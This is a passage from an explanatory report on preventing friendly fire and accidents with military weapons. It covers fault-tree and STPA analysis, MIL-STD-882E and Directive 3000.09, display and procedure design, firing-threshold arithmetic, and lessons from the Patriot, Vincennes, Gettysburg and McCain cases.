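The figures in this example are illustrative. On each firing day, the airfield gun has 6 chances in 100,000 of swinging because of a broken linkage, 3 because of a loose bearing sensor and 1 because of swapped wires. Any of these is enough, so the gun makes an uncommanded swing on 10 firing days in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. It fires during half of those swings, and there are people in the new arc 80 percent of the time:

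1/10,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4 in 100,000 firing days

If the crew fits an end-stop that fails 1 percent of the time, for reasons unrelated to the swing, the risk falls to 1 percent of its previous value.

But the same event can cause the swing and disable the stop. A technician might remove the stop to reach the gearbox, reassemble the linkage badly and forget to put the stop back. If 10 percent of swing faults disable the stop in this way, and the stop fails in 1 percent of the rest, its total failure rate is:

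0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109, or about 11 percent

The risk then falls only about 9-fold. This is the effect of common-cause failure, and adding more stops does little to correct it.

| Arrangement | Risk per firing day | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 40 in a million | none |
| One stop, fully independent | 0.4 in a million | 100-fold |
| One stop, 10% of swing faults disable it | 4.4 in a million | 9-fold |
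| Two stops, 10% of swing faults disable both | 4.0 in a million | 10-fold |
| One stop, 1% of swing faults disable it | 0.8 in a million | 50-fold |

A second stop adds little protection because a technician who forgets one may forget both. Reducing the shared faults to 1 percent helps much more, and may require only a rule that someone other than the person who made the repair checks the stop before firing resumes.

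The result is only as accurate as the inputs. If recoil causes the swing, for example, the gun is always firing when it swings, so the chance that it is firing rises from 50 to 100 percent and the risk doubles. An engineer would also have struggled to estimate the chance of a broken pin at Lohatla before the accident. Treating a broken pin as rare in a fault tree would have been badly wrong, since about a fifth of the army's guns turned out to have one.

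### The US military's safety standard

The US military uses MIL-STD-882 to judge whether such a risk is acceptable. The current revision, E, dates from 2012, and GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the September 2023 amendment as the latest version. A 2024 briefing published by NDIA, a US defence-industry association, reported 62 gaps in the standard and outlined plans for a revision F if the responsible bodies approved it.

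Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, engineers assign each hazard one of four severities, from negligible to catastrophic, which includes any death. They also assign it one of six probability levels, usually based on how likely it is to occur during the life of one item. A table combines severity and probability into a high, serious, medium or low risk. The higher the risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it.

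The airfield gun shows how common-cause failure affects this rating. If it fires on 20 days a year for 25 years, it has 500 firing days. The accidents could all kill, so only the probability changes. The levels below use the standard's example thresholds.

| Arrangement | Chance in the gun's life | Probability level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | 2% | Probable | High |
| One stop, fully independent | 0.02% | Remote | Serious |
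| One stop, 10% of swing faults disable it | 0.2% | Occasional | High |

An engineer who wrongly assumed that the stop was independent would therefore rate the risk too low, and a less senior official could then accept it.

The standard also ranks remedies. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, then reduce it by changing the design, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on signs, procedures and training last. A gun that physically cannot point at its own side is therefore preferable to one with a warning lamp. However, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, a contract that cites the standard makes only its definitions and general requirements mandatory. The manufacturer doesn't have to carry out the detailed analyses unless the contract names them as specific tasks.

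Software needs different treatment because it doesn't wear out like a pin. A programming error may stay hidden for years and then appear every time the same conditions occur. LDRA, a maker of software-testing tools, quotes the standard's statement that software reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". Under the standard, the amount of checking instead depends on how bad the accident could be and how much control the software has over the hazard.

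An ARDEC briefing calls the highest of the five categories of control "Autonomous". In this category, software controls dangerous equipment, and no person or safety device has a planned way to intervene before an accident. This is yet another meaning of the word. A remote-controlled gun for which a person chooses every target could still fall into this category if its software can swing the barrel faster than anyone or anything can stop it.

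If an accident could be fatal, software in the top category needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. Software in the middle category, which shares control with independent safeguards, does not need the code analysis. If the developers skip the required work on the most critical software, the hazard counts as high-risk by default under the standard.

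This is a sensible way to decide what to check most carefully, but it can't guarantee that anyone has thought of the right requirements. Patriot's software classified the Tornado by the criteria its engineers had given it, and more tests against those criteria would only have confirmed that it followed them.

### Looking for unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, developed a method for accidents in which the parts may all work as designed. It is called STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis. The analyst treats the weapon, its crew and their superiors as a chain of controllers, each of which issues commands and receives feedback, and proceeds in four steps:

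1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a gun hitting its own troops, and the conditions that could lead to them, such as a loaded gun pointing outside its arc.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what commands each part and how information comes back.
3. For each command, find the situations in which it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon.
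4. Work out how each case could arise, including through false feedback, and how a correct command could go unexecuted.

A few entries for a gun mount might look like this:

| Command | How it becomes unsafe | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | The crew doesn't give it while the gun swings | The readout repeats the ordered bearing instead of the measured one |
| Fire | The gunner gives it while the barrel points at a neighbouring gun | The gunner is watching the target area and can't see where the barrel points |
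| Resume firing | An officer gives it before the technicians have closed the clamp | The repair drill has no final check |
| Turn left | The motor keeps receiving it at the edge of the arc | The bearing sensor has worked loose |

The fourth step also covers the selector lever at Lohatla. An analyst would ask how the crew knows that the gearbox has changed to hand drive when commanded. If the crew can see only the lever, it has no way to know, and the analyst would recommend a sensor on the clutch itself. The analyst could reach this finding without knowing that the pin is weak.

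A fault tree for the same mount would lead more directly to the pin, because the analyst asks which parts could break and let the gun swing. It would also show whether an end-stop would reduce the risk more than a second pin. A careful analyst could include the misleading lever in the tree too, but the method doesn't prompt the analyst to look for it. STPA does, but it gives no probabilities, so the analyst may end up with hundreds of dangerous scenarios and no way to tell which are worth spending money on.

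STPA can also lead the analyst to causes far from the weapon. McCarthy, who applied the same theory to the Patriot shootdowns, looked beyond the battery to headquarters, which could have sent the battery's crew narrower criteria for recognising missiles. Leveson has reported that an early study for the US Missile Defense Agency found so many ways for an interceptor to launch inadvertently, many of them with every component working as intended, that the agency delayed deployment and testing by six months. She is describing her own method, but her account is useful evidence because the agency accepted a costly delay that it had strong reasons to avoid.

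Both methods can miss a danger outside the system the analyst has drawn. A drawing of one gun on a test stand shows no neighbours that the gun could hit. Participants in a 2007 workshop listed "defining the system boundary" among the field's fundamental limitations (Michael, Hauraz and Pace, 2007, in *Proceedings of the First IEEE International Workshop on Safety of Systems*). For a mount, it makes sense to do the STPA first, with the whole firing line in the drawing, and then use a fault tree to compare the remedies.

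### What Directive 3000.09 requires

MIL-STD-882 applies to all kinds of military equipment, from trucks to missiles. The Pentagon has a separate policy for autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. It also covers "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected but may track them, time the shot or steer the missile automatically. A remote-controlled gun with automatic tracking would therefore be covered, but apparently not one that a crew aims and fires entirely by hand.

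The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term covers both firing on a jet that software has mistaken for a missile and firing a gun that has swung towards its own crew. The directive's definition of failure includes malfunctions, coding errors, human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming and unexpected battlefield situations. Designers are therefore responsible for misleading displays too.

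The directive requires weapons to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures, but defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It doesn't require the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fired would achieve that. A weapon must also keep each engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended, or else break off or request further input from the operator. Like a no-fire zone, this limit can fail if the weapon has a wrong bearing or position, because it may not detect that it has left the area.

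The services must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. If a system changes after its first operational test, they must check that critical safety features still work. These rules apply however the military buys the weapon, so a service would still have to test one bought through an urgent request like the one that rushed SWORDS to Iraq. Software that uses AI must also be quick to reprogram, but that would help with the robot on the muddy road only if the services also repeated the safety tests quickly.

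The interface has to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. It also has to give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. In Hawley's account, the officer who unknowingly set off the launch at the F/A-18C lacked this information about Patriot's mode. The directive states goals and leaves the choice of devices to engineers. It relies on MIL-STD-882E for hardware and software safety and does not specifically require an end-stop or a brake.

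Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, as long as they target equipment rather than people. The exemption would probably cover an automatic anti-drone turret, although much of the evidence of fratricide comes from supervised air defence. Exempt weapons must still meet the design and testing rules, but senior officials don't have to confirm that they do.

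The category "semi-autonomous" has a further gap. The directive counts homing missiles as semi-autonomous if procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. This can fail, as it did in 1991, when a person chose a proper target for a HARM but the missile locked onto a US radar.

### Changes in 2026

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the January 2023 version of the directive as the most recent. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and then review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early October, so the 2023 text is the best guide to the rules.

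The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also requires military AI to be "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. For a weapon, that would require trustworthy feedback and a working stop control. The memorandum sets no time limit for the corrective action, yet an operator who takes a minute to act can stop a drone boat on a long patrol but not a gun that is already swinging.

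A week later, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger to American and allied troops if the update shortened testing or limited human judgement. According to Senator Gallego's office (2026), he asked, among other things, how the new directive would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from killing US service members by mistake.

Analysts have argued more about definitions. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that software which selects targets and directs other weapons should count as an autonomous weapon itself. This would matter for friendly fire because one false label in such software could reach every weapon connected to it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* would keep the existing definitions but tighten them.

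Hegseth made a narrower change on 28 September, when he signed a memo to speed up the introduction of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues.

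Much of this is reasonable, since a second review of an unchanged turret wastes time in which drones may kill people. But officials may look for material changes only in the turret. If one unit places a single turret on a hilltop and another places six in a row beside a barracks, the equipment is identical, but the chance in the fault tree that someone is in the arc of fire might rise from 5 to 80 percent. A reviewer should treat the new layout as a material change, but it is unclear whether the memo would lead anyone to do so.

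### Will complex weapons fail anyway?

According to normal-accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984 and Scharre applied to Patriot, people can't find most dangerous combinations of faults in advance if a system is both complex and tightly coupled. Hazard analysis assumes that they can. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that operators can't see, and tight coupling leaves no slack between the parts, so a problem spreads before anyone can understand it. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, argues that many autonomous weapons would be both complex and tightly coupled.

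The theory is a particular problem for this section's remedies because it treats backup devices as a possible cause of accidents. Each one adds parts that can fail or interact, makes the system harder to understand, and may encourage people to take more risks. The fault tree can show how this extra risk-taking might cancel out the benefit of a stop. Suppose a crew without a stop keeps almost everyone away, so people are in the new arc only 8 percent of the time. The risk is then 4 in a million per firing day. After the crew fits a stop, people drift back and are in the arc 80 percent of the time again. If 10 percent of swing faults also disable the stop, the risk is 4.4 in a million, slightly higher than before.

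Defenders of high-reliability theory reply that some organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents. UNIDIR gives aircraft carrier crews, nuclear power plants and air traffic control as examples. According to the theory, such organisations put safety first, duplicate important functions, let people on the spot respond to surprises, train constantly and learn from small errors. On this view, accidents result from poor management rather than from an unavoidable property of the machine.

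UNIDIR doubts that armies can put safety first. A commander might prefer radio silence to being able to monitor a weapon and shut it down, and an unpredictable weapon is harder for the enemy to counter. Armies also struggle to learn from failures that people conceal or report badly. The South African case supports this concern, because the pin had already failed abroad but the warning never reached the army. The later inquiry was secret, which may have kept armies with similar guns from learning from it.

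The Gettysburg case is harder to interpret. The cruiser shot down a jet from the aircraft carrier it was escorting, and carriers are the high-reliability theorists' favourite example. The theorists could fairly reply from the investigation that the cruiser lacked the constant joint training their theory requires. But if every accident shows that the organisation was not reliable enough, no accident can count against the theory. Normal-accident theory has a similar problem. It predicts that accidents will happen eventually but not when, so a long safe period can't refute it.

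The two sides disagree less about a gun mount than about a network of radars and missile batteries. A mount is tightly coupled, but the danger is simple to define, because the barrel must stay within a known arc. A steel stop blocks a swing beyond that arc whatever the cause, even one that no analyst foresaw. Perrow's pessimism is more convincing for air defence, where friendly and enemy aircraft can share the same airspace, so no fixed limit separates them. Patriot's closest equivalent to an end-stop in 2003 was the Air Force's ban on firing without approval, even in self-defence.

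## Displays, procedures and training that expose a false picture

An air-defence crew has no equivalent of the steel stop, so it has to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones itself. To do that, it must notice when its picture of the sky is wrong. Designers can make a false picture look different from a true one, and commanders can give crews procedures and practice for questioning what they see.

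### Design rules for displays

Each kind of indication fault has a matching design rule. The examples again concern the invented airfield gun.

| Fault | Design rule | On the airfield gun | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The readout repeats the command or gives a wrong value | Measure the part that moves, and show the result beside the command | The cabin shows the ordered bearing, the measured bearing and the difference | A faulty sensor, unless a second sensor disagrees with it |
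| An old value looks current | Show the value's age | The helicopter's symbol fades and carries the note "18 seconds old" | A fresh report of a false position |
| A missing value looks like a real one | Give "unknown" and "not working" their own symbols | "No reply" changes to "interrogator failed" | A fault that the self-test doesn't cover |
| A correct value belongs to another object | Keep one number for one object, and announce any change | "Track 12 is now track 31" stays on the screen until someone acknowledges it | Two objects that the radar has merged |
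| A device restarts with default settings | Leave the setting blank until someone confirms it | After a power cut, the gun won't fire until the crew has re-entered its forbidden sectors | A crew that confirms without reading |

Showing the age of a position still leaves the crew to work out how far the aircraft may have gone. The software can do this for them:

radius = top speed × age of the last position

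If a helicopter can fly at up to 60 metres a second and the radar lost it 20 seconds ago, it is within 1,200 metres of its last known position. The console can draw this area as a growing circle. If a new track then appears 900 metres from that position, the crew can see that it may be the missing helicopter. After three minutes the circle is more than 20 kilometres across, which is inconvenient for the crew but accurately shows where the helicopter could be.

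Interlocks also need to handle unknown values safely. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the Gettysburg shootdown, claims that the cruiser's missile system automatically challenges a target by IFF before any shot and blocks the shot if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. If this one commentator is right, the interlock protects only aircraft whose replies get through, and it permits the shot when the ship's own interrogator is broken. A safer version would also block the shot whenever the interrogator failed its self-test. It would need an override so that a ship under attack could still fire with a broken interrogator.

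Warning the crew of every fault may produce too many alarms. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) gives a second-hand figure of 11 breakdowns a day, on average, in the cruiser's identification systems. At that rate an alarm would sound about every two hours, and sailors would soon learn to ignore it. According to Ding, operators of the navigation system on the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, told investigators that they ignored the system's fault notices because the displays were hard to interpret. It may be better to change a track's label from "unknown" to "unknown, IFF not working", because the crew is already looking there.

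### Redesigning the GPS receiver

The satellite receiver used near Kandahar in 2001 shows how several of these rules work together. In the unnamed official's account, the controller changed the battery, read his own position off the screen and sent it to the bomber as the target. A safer receiver would work like this:

1. The screen has two lines with permanent labels, "my position" and "target". After a battery change, the receiver fills in the first line and leaves the second blank.
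2. The receiver keeps targets in a memory that survives a loss of power. It offers the last one with its age, such as "recorded 6 minutes ago", and the controller has to accept it before it returns to the target line.
3. The receiver converts a stored position between minutes and seconds and decimal degrees, so the controller doesn't have to calculate the target again for a second aircraft.
4. Beside the target's coordinates, the screen shows its distance and direction from the controller.
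5. Before sending a target, the controller has to confirm the distance and direction. If the distance is below a set limit, the receiver warns that the target is close to the user.

In the earlier example, the target was at latitude 31.5083 degrees and the controller at 31.5263. The fourth step converts these similar numbers into distances from the controller, "2.0 km south" and "0.0 km". A controller who expects the enemy to be two kilometres away is unlikely to overlook a zero. An "Are you sure?" prompt alone would have helped less, because the controller was already confident.

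The redesign has limits. Troops in a close fight may need a bomb dropped within a few hundred metres of them, so they must be able to override the warning, and they may get used to doing so. The receiver also can't detect that the target is another friendly unit's position, or check coordinates that the controller reads out over the radio. The bomber's crew could check those coordinates if the controller also reported his own position and the aircraft's computer calculated the distance between the two. This would have worked even with the old receiver, and the people checking would not be the ones who made the original mistake.

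### Procedures that catch errors

A check on a display is useful only if it can show that the display is wrong. The crew of the Vincennes called the Iranian airliner on the radio 12 times without an answer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. If the pilots weren't listening to that frequency, or didn't realise that the ship was calling them, 12 unanswered calls were no stronger evidence of an enemy than one.

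A better check is to ask someone who should know the answer. The Gettysburg's observers believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, but the carrier could presumably have told them how many were still flying. The Washington Times quotes the investigation's finding that "multiple data points" should have identified the jets as friendly, so a crew that looked for this information could have found it.

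The watch handover should cover the state of the equipment and what it means for firing. A note that IFF has not displayed Mode 5 replies since 9:40 p.m. helps a technician, but the new watch also needs an instruction, such as "a missing reply proves nothing tonight, so call the carrier before engaging an unknown". On the Gettysburg, the new watch didn't know about the IFF failure. Task & Purpose reports that "physiological and psychological factors" may also have reduced the watch's understanding of events, which is a reason to write the instruction down rather than rely on a tired sailor's memory. The new watch can also test the equipment by challenging an aircraft it has already identified, such as the ship's own helicopter. If that aircraft's reply doesn't appear, the crew knows not to rely on missing replies when identifying other aircraft.

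Any member of a crew should also be able to stop the firing. The Navy had a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The first person on the strike group's staff to notice that something was wrong was a lawyer, who would have found it easier to say one agreed word than to persuade a senior officer. But the word has to reach the person at the firing controls, who must stop firing before asking why. On the Gettysburg, people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. Someone may also call a halt by mistake when a real missile is approaching. A ten-second halt is acceptable if the missile is a minute away but may be fatal if it is ten seconds away, so a commander might suspend the rule during a mass attack.

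Crews need to train with false alarms and broken equipment. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but the British inquiry found that the training had not focused on identifying false alarms, according to the Ministry of Defence. A crew that fires at every missile symbol gets full marks in a drill where every symbol stands for a real missile, but only half marks if half the symbols are false. The Defense Science Board, quoted by Hawley, recommended "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". An instructor could, for example, remove the IFF codes without telling the crew and time how long they take to notice. If almost all the alarms are false, though, the crew will learn to hesitate.

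Such drills take time. An official in the Truman's strike group told investigators that the group's joint exercise had been too short to learn from, because when something went wrong, the group had to move to the next item on the list instead of trying again.

### When to fire

When time runs out, the crew has to act on the evidence it has. Suppose that hitting a friendly aircraft kills two people, ignoring a real missile kills 20, and a prompt shot always stops the missile. If p is the chance that the track is a missile:

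expected deaths if the crew fires = 2 × (1 − p)

expected deaths if the crew holds fire = 20 × p

The two are equal when p is 2 ÷ 22, or about 9 percent. Above that, firing costs fewer lives on average.

In the earlier illustrative figures, a track that didn't answer IFF and flew like a missile had a 49 percent chance of being one. The crew should therefore fire, even though they will hit a friendly aircraft about half the time. A commander who found this intolerable might forbid firing when the chance of a missile is below 60 percent, but expected deaths would rise almost tenfold. Calling headquarters, the check shown in the table, works much better. It clears 90 percent of friendly aircraft but also wrongly clears 1 percent of missiles.

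| What the crew does | Expected deaths from hitting friends | Expected deaths from missiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at once | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Holds fire because of a 60% threshold | 0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Checks first, with no harm from the delay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Checks first, and the delay lets 5% of missiles through | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Checks first, and the delay lets 20% of missiles through | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

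The check saves lives as long as the delay lets through fewer than about 8 percent of the missiles the crew would otherwise have stopped. Waiting can serve as a check if the software is likely to reclassify the track, as it probably would have with the Tornado.

Delay is much more dangerous in a heavy attack. With one friendly aircraft for every missile, a track with the same two signs had a 99.9 percent chance of being a missile. If headquarters cleared the track, the chance would still be about 91 percent and the crew should fire anyway, so the call would be useless. If the delay from calling let just 1 percent of missiles through, it would cause 0.2 expected deaths, about 100 times as many as firing at once. Conditions in the Gulf in March 2026 may have been closer to this case than conditions in 2003 were. Air defences in several countries had intercepted hundreds of Iranian missiles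 and drones by the time the three F-15Es were lost over Kuwait, according to NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*. Holding fire may have been the fatal mistake at Tower 22 in Jordan, where preliminary reports cited by Baldor and Madhani suggested that troops mistook an enemy drone for an American one.

Correct information about the equipment can save lives without causing any delay. A crew that doesn't know its IFF codes are missing will think the chance of a missile is 49 percent when it is really 1.9 percent. At the real chance, firing causes about 2.0 deaths on average and holding fire about 0.4. Telling the crew about the missing codes at the handover would take one sentence and save an average of about 1.6 lives for each such track, with no change to the crew's threshold for firing.

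The threshold depends on who is in danger. If a missile threatens three people beside a radar rather than a barracks, ignoring it would kill three people, and the threshold rises to 2 ÷ 5, or 40 percent. A battery firing only to defend itself should therefore require better evidence before firing than one protecting many people. If the only friendly object that could be there is an uncrewed drone, shooting it down would kill no one on board and the threshold falls to zero, so soldiers in Ukraine may be right to shoot at any small drone.

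### What changed after the accidents

In August 1988, after an Aegis cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify the cruisers' displays of critical information about approaching targets and test operators psychologically to make sure they were ready for combat.

It is debatable how much a better altitude display would have helped the Vincennes. According to the Los Angeles Times, the report that the airliner was descending came only 20 to 30 seconds before Captain Rogers fired, when he already had his superior's permission. Admiral Crowe said that even without the mistaken IFF report, the crew would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified, assumed hostile". But Rogers had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and an arrow showing a steady climb would have been evidence against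 an attack throughout.

After the loss of the Tornado, the head of RAF Strike Command added three recommendations to the inquiry's. The cockpit warning should respond to every kind of IFF failure, every aircraft should complete a challenge-and-reply check with a controller after take-off, and doctrine should be reviewed to improve liaison and airspace coordination. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence wrote that the recommendations were being implemented.

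The two IFF measures complement each other. The check can't detect a transponder failure that happens after it, while the warning covers the whole flight but may itself be faulty. Suppose transponders fail on 2 percent of flights, half of them before the check and half after it, and the warning works nine times out of ten. Pilots would then be unaware of a failed transponder on only 0.1 percent of flights. Pilots who knew of a failure could follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF.

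The Army wrote new software for Patriot and tried moving the firing decision from the two people in a battery's van to a larger team at the battalion's command post. When the Army tested these changes in 2006, friendly fire was still frequent. Hawley, who took part in the evaluation, saw testers script events to work around the crews' poor training. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the new arrangement would perform with a well-trained crew, but it shows that new software alone had not solved the problem.

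Hawley also found that the Army handled equipment faults and training faults differently. If a test reveals an equipment fault, the programme's manager must submit a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. The evaluator of the 2006 test believed it had no authority to demand such a plan for training. The training problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software. Hawley did report some progress, including a demonstration of new training methods in one air-defence unit, which he called a tentative first step.

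After the Gettysburg shootdown, officials told reporters, including The War Zone, that the Navy had spent over $55 million on correcting Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. These figures measure effort, and the published accounts contain nothing about whether IFF now fails less often. In Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), a senior official admitted that he couldn't say "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that could happen. He also said that 18,000 posts at sea were unfilled, which probably makes it harder to find time for drills. More promisingly, the admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of units. In 2003, Patriot crews received no such warning about the false missiles that a battery in Jordan had already seen.

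Even a long period without accidents would be weak evidence of improvement. If a fleet in combat shoots down one friendly aircraft every two years on average, and nothing improves, it still has a 37 percent chance of shooting down none in the next two years. Its chance of shooting down none in six years of similar fighting is 5 percent.

Near misses could provide an answer sooner because there are more of them. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that, during the 2026 war with Iran, a US official told CNN that near misses "have been common" in the Strait of Hormuz, where aircraft have to get close to drones and missiles to stop them. If a force recorded 30 near misses in one year and 15 in the next, luck would be unlikely to explain the drop, provided that the amount of fighting and people's willingness to report stayed the same. It is hard to guarantee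 that willingness to report will stay the same. Air Force Times reported that aircrew accounts appeared on social media after the Gettysburg shootdown, and that investigators linked this to anger that nobody was acting to prevent a repeat.

### Why confusing displays reach the crew

The Navy promised better displays for Aegis only after 290 people had died. Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software, which usually follows the "waterfall" model. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and users test it near the end, when basic changes are slow and expensive. Ding argues that this process produces awkward displays, leaves developers unaware of how crews will use the system, and lets known faults go uncorrected.

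His best evidence about displays comes from Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of this kind. In the 1970s he wanted the screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he remembers screaming at his boss about it. He also recalls that the Navy discussed the software requirements with the company in a single meeting of a few hours. Jaffe lost the argument and later events seemed to prove him right, so his memory may be selective.

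The evidence on testing is less open to this objection, because congressional auditors finished their interviews about Aegis and other systems in March 1988, before the airliner was shot down. They found that crews in tests could roughly predict a threat's direction, timing and type. Patriot had similar problems. Hawley told Ding that "an insect could land on" one early control panel and change the settings, but the Army fielded it because it had already spent the money.

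In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The cause was a timing error in the battery's software that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

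The third accident Ding discusses is the collision of the USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. In its backup mode, the ship's navigation system let people at different stations take over the steering, and the crew became confused about who controlled which propeller. The system's developers had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting the Navy's human factors specialists. Crews surveyed after the accident overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and the Navy decided to bring back physical throttles. Ding sees no evidence that users will have a say in the redesign. That assessment seems harsh, since users had asked for the physical throttles.

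He contrasts this with Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit that develops its programs with regular feedback from users. Its flight-planning tool began to fail under the load of the Kabul evacuation in August 2021, and the team fixed it within 12 hours.

There are at least three rival explanations for the weapons accidents.

| Explanation | Supporting evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Human error under stress | The Vincennes had correct altitude data, and the crew misreported it | It doesn't explain why sailors had to do subtraction in battle |
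| Normal accidents, from interactions that nobody could foresee | Aegis reassigned the airliner's track number; Patriot radars interfered with one another | Tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles |
| Poor training and organisation | The Army put inexperienced people in key Patriot positions | Even a good crew has to use the display it is given |
| Late feedback from users (Ding) | Jaffe's lost argument, and known faults that nobody corrected | The Pentagon buys most of its software this way, and few systems have killed friendly forces |

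These explanations can all be partly true, as Ding accepts. He argues that late feedback is often the earlier cause, because it produces systems that are too complex to understand or that even well-run units can't operate safely. His case is stronger because he chose accidents that supporters of the other theories often cite. But three failures and one success can't show how much the waterfall model adds to the risk. The success also came from planning flights, where nobody had to decide within a minute whether to shoot. Ding acknowledges that one operation doesn't prove long-term safety.

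The Gettysburg shootdown happened two months after his article appeared and fits part of it. The IFF fault affected ships across the fleet and had been present on the cruiser for weeks. But the published findings don't show when the developers learned of the fault, and the lack of joint training supports the organisational explanation equally well.

Ding's evidence therefore helps explain why crews received awkward displays, but it is weaker on how many accidents a different process would have prevented. Frequent updates also burden crews, who have to relearn the system each time. Hawley writes that the Army's evaluators assessed Patriot's new software after the 2006 test and concluded that it required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.
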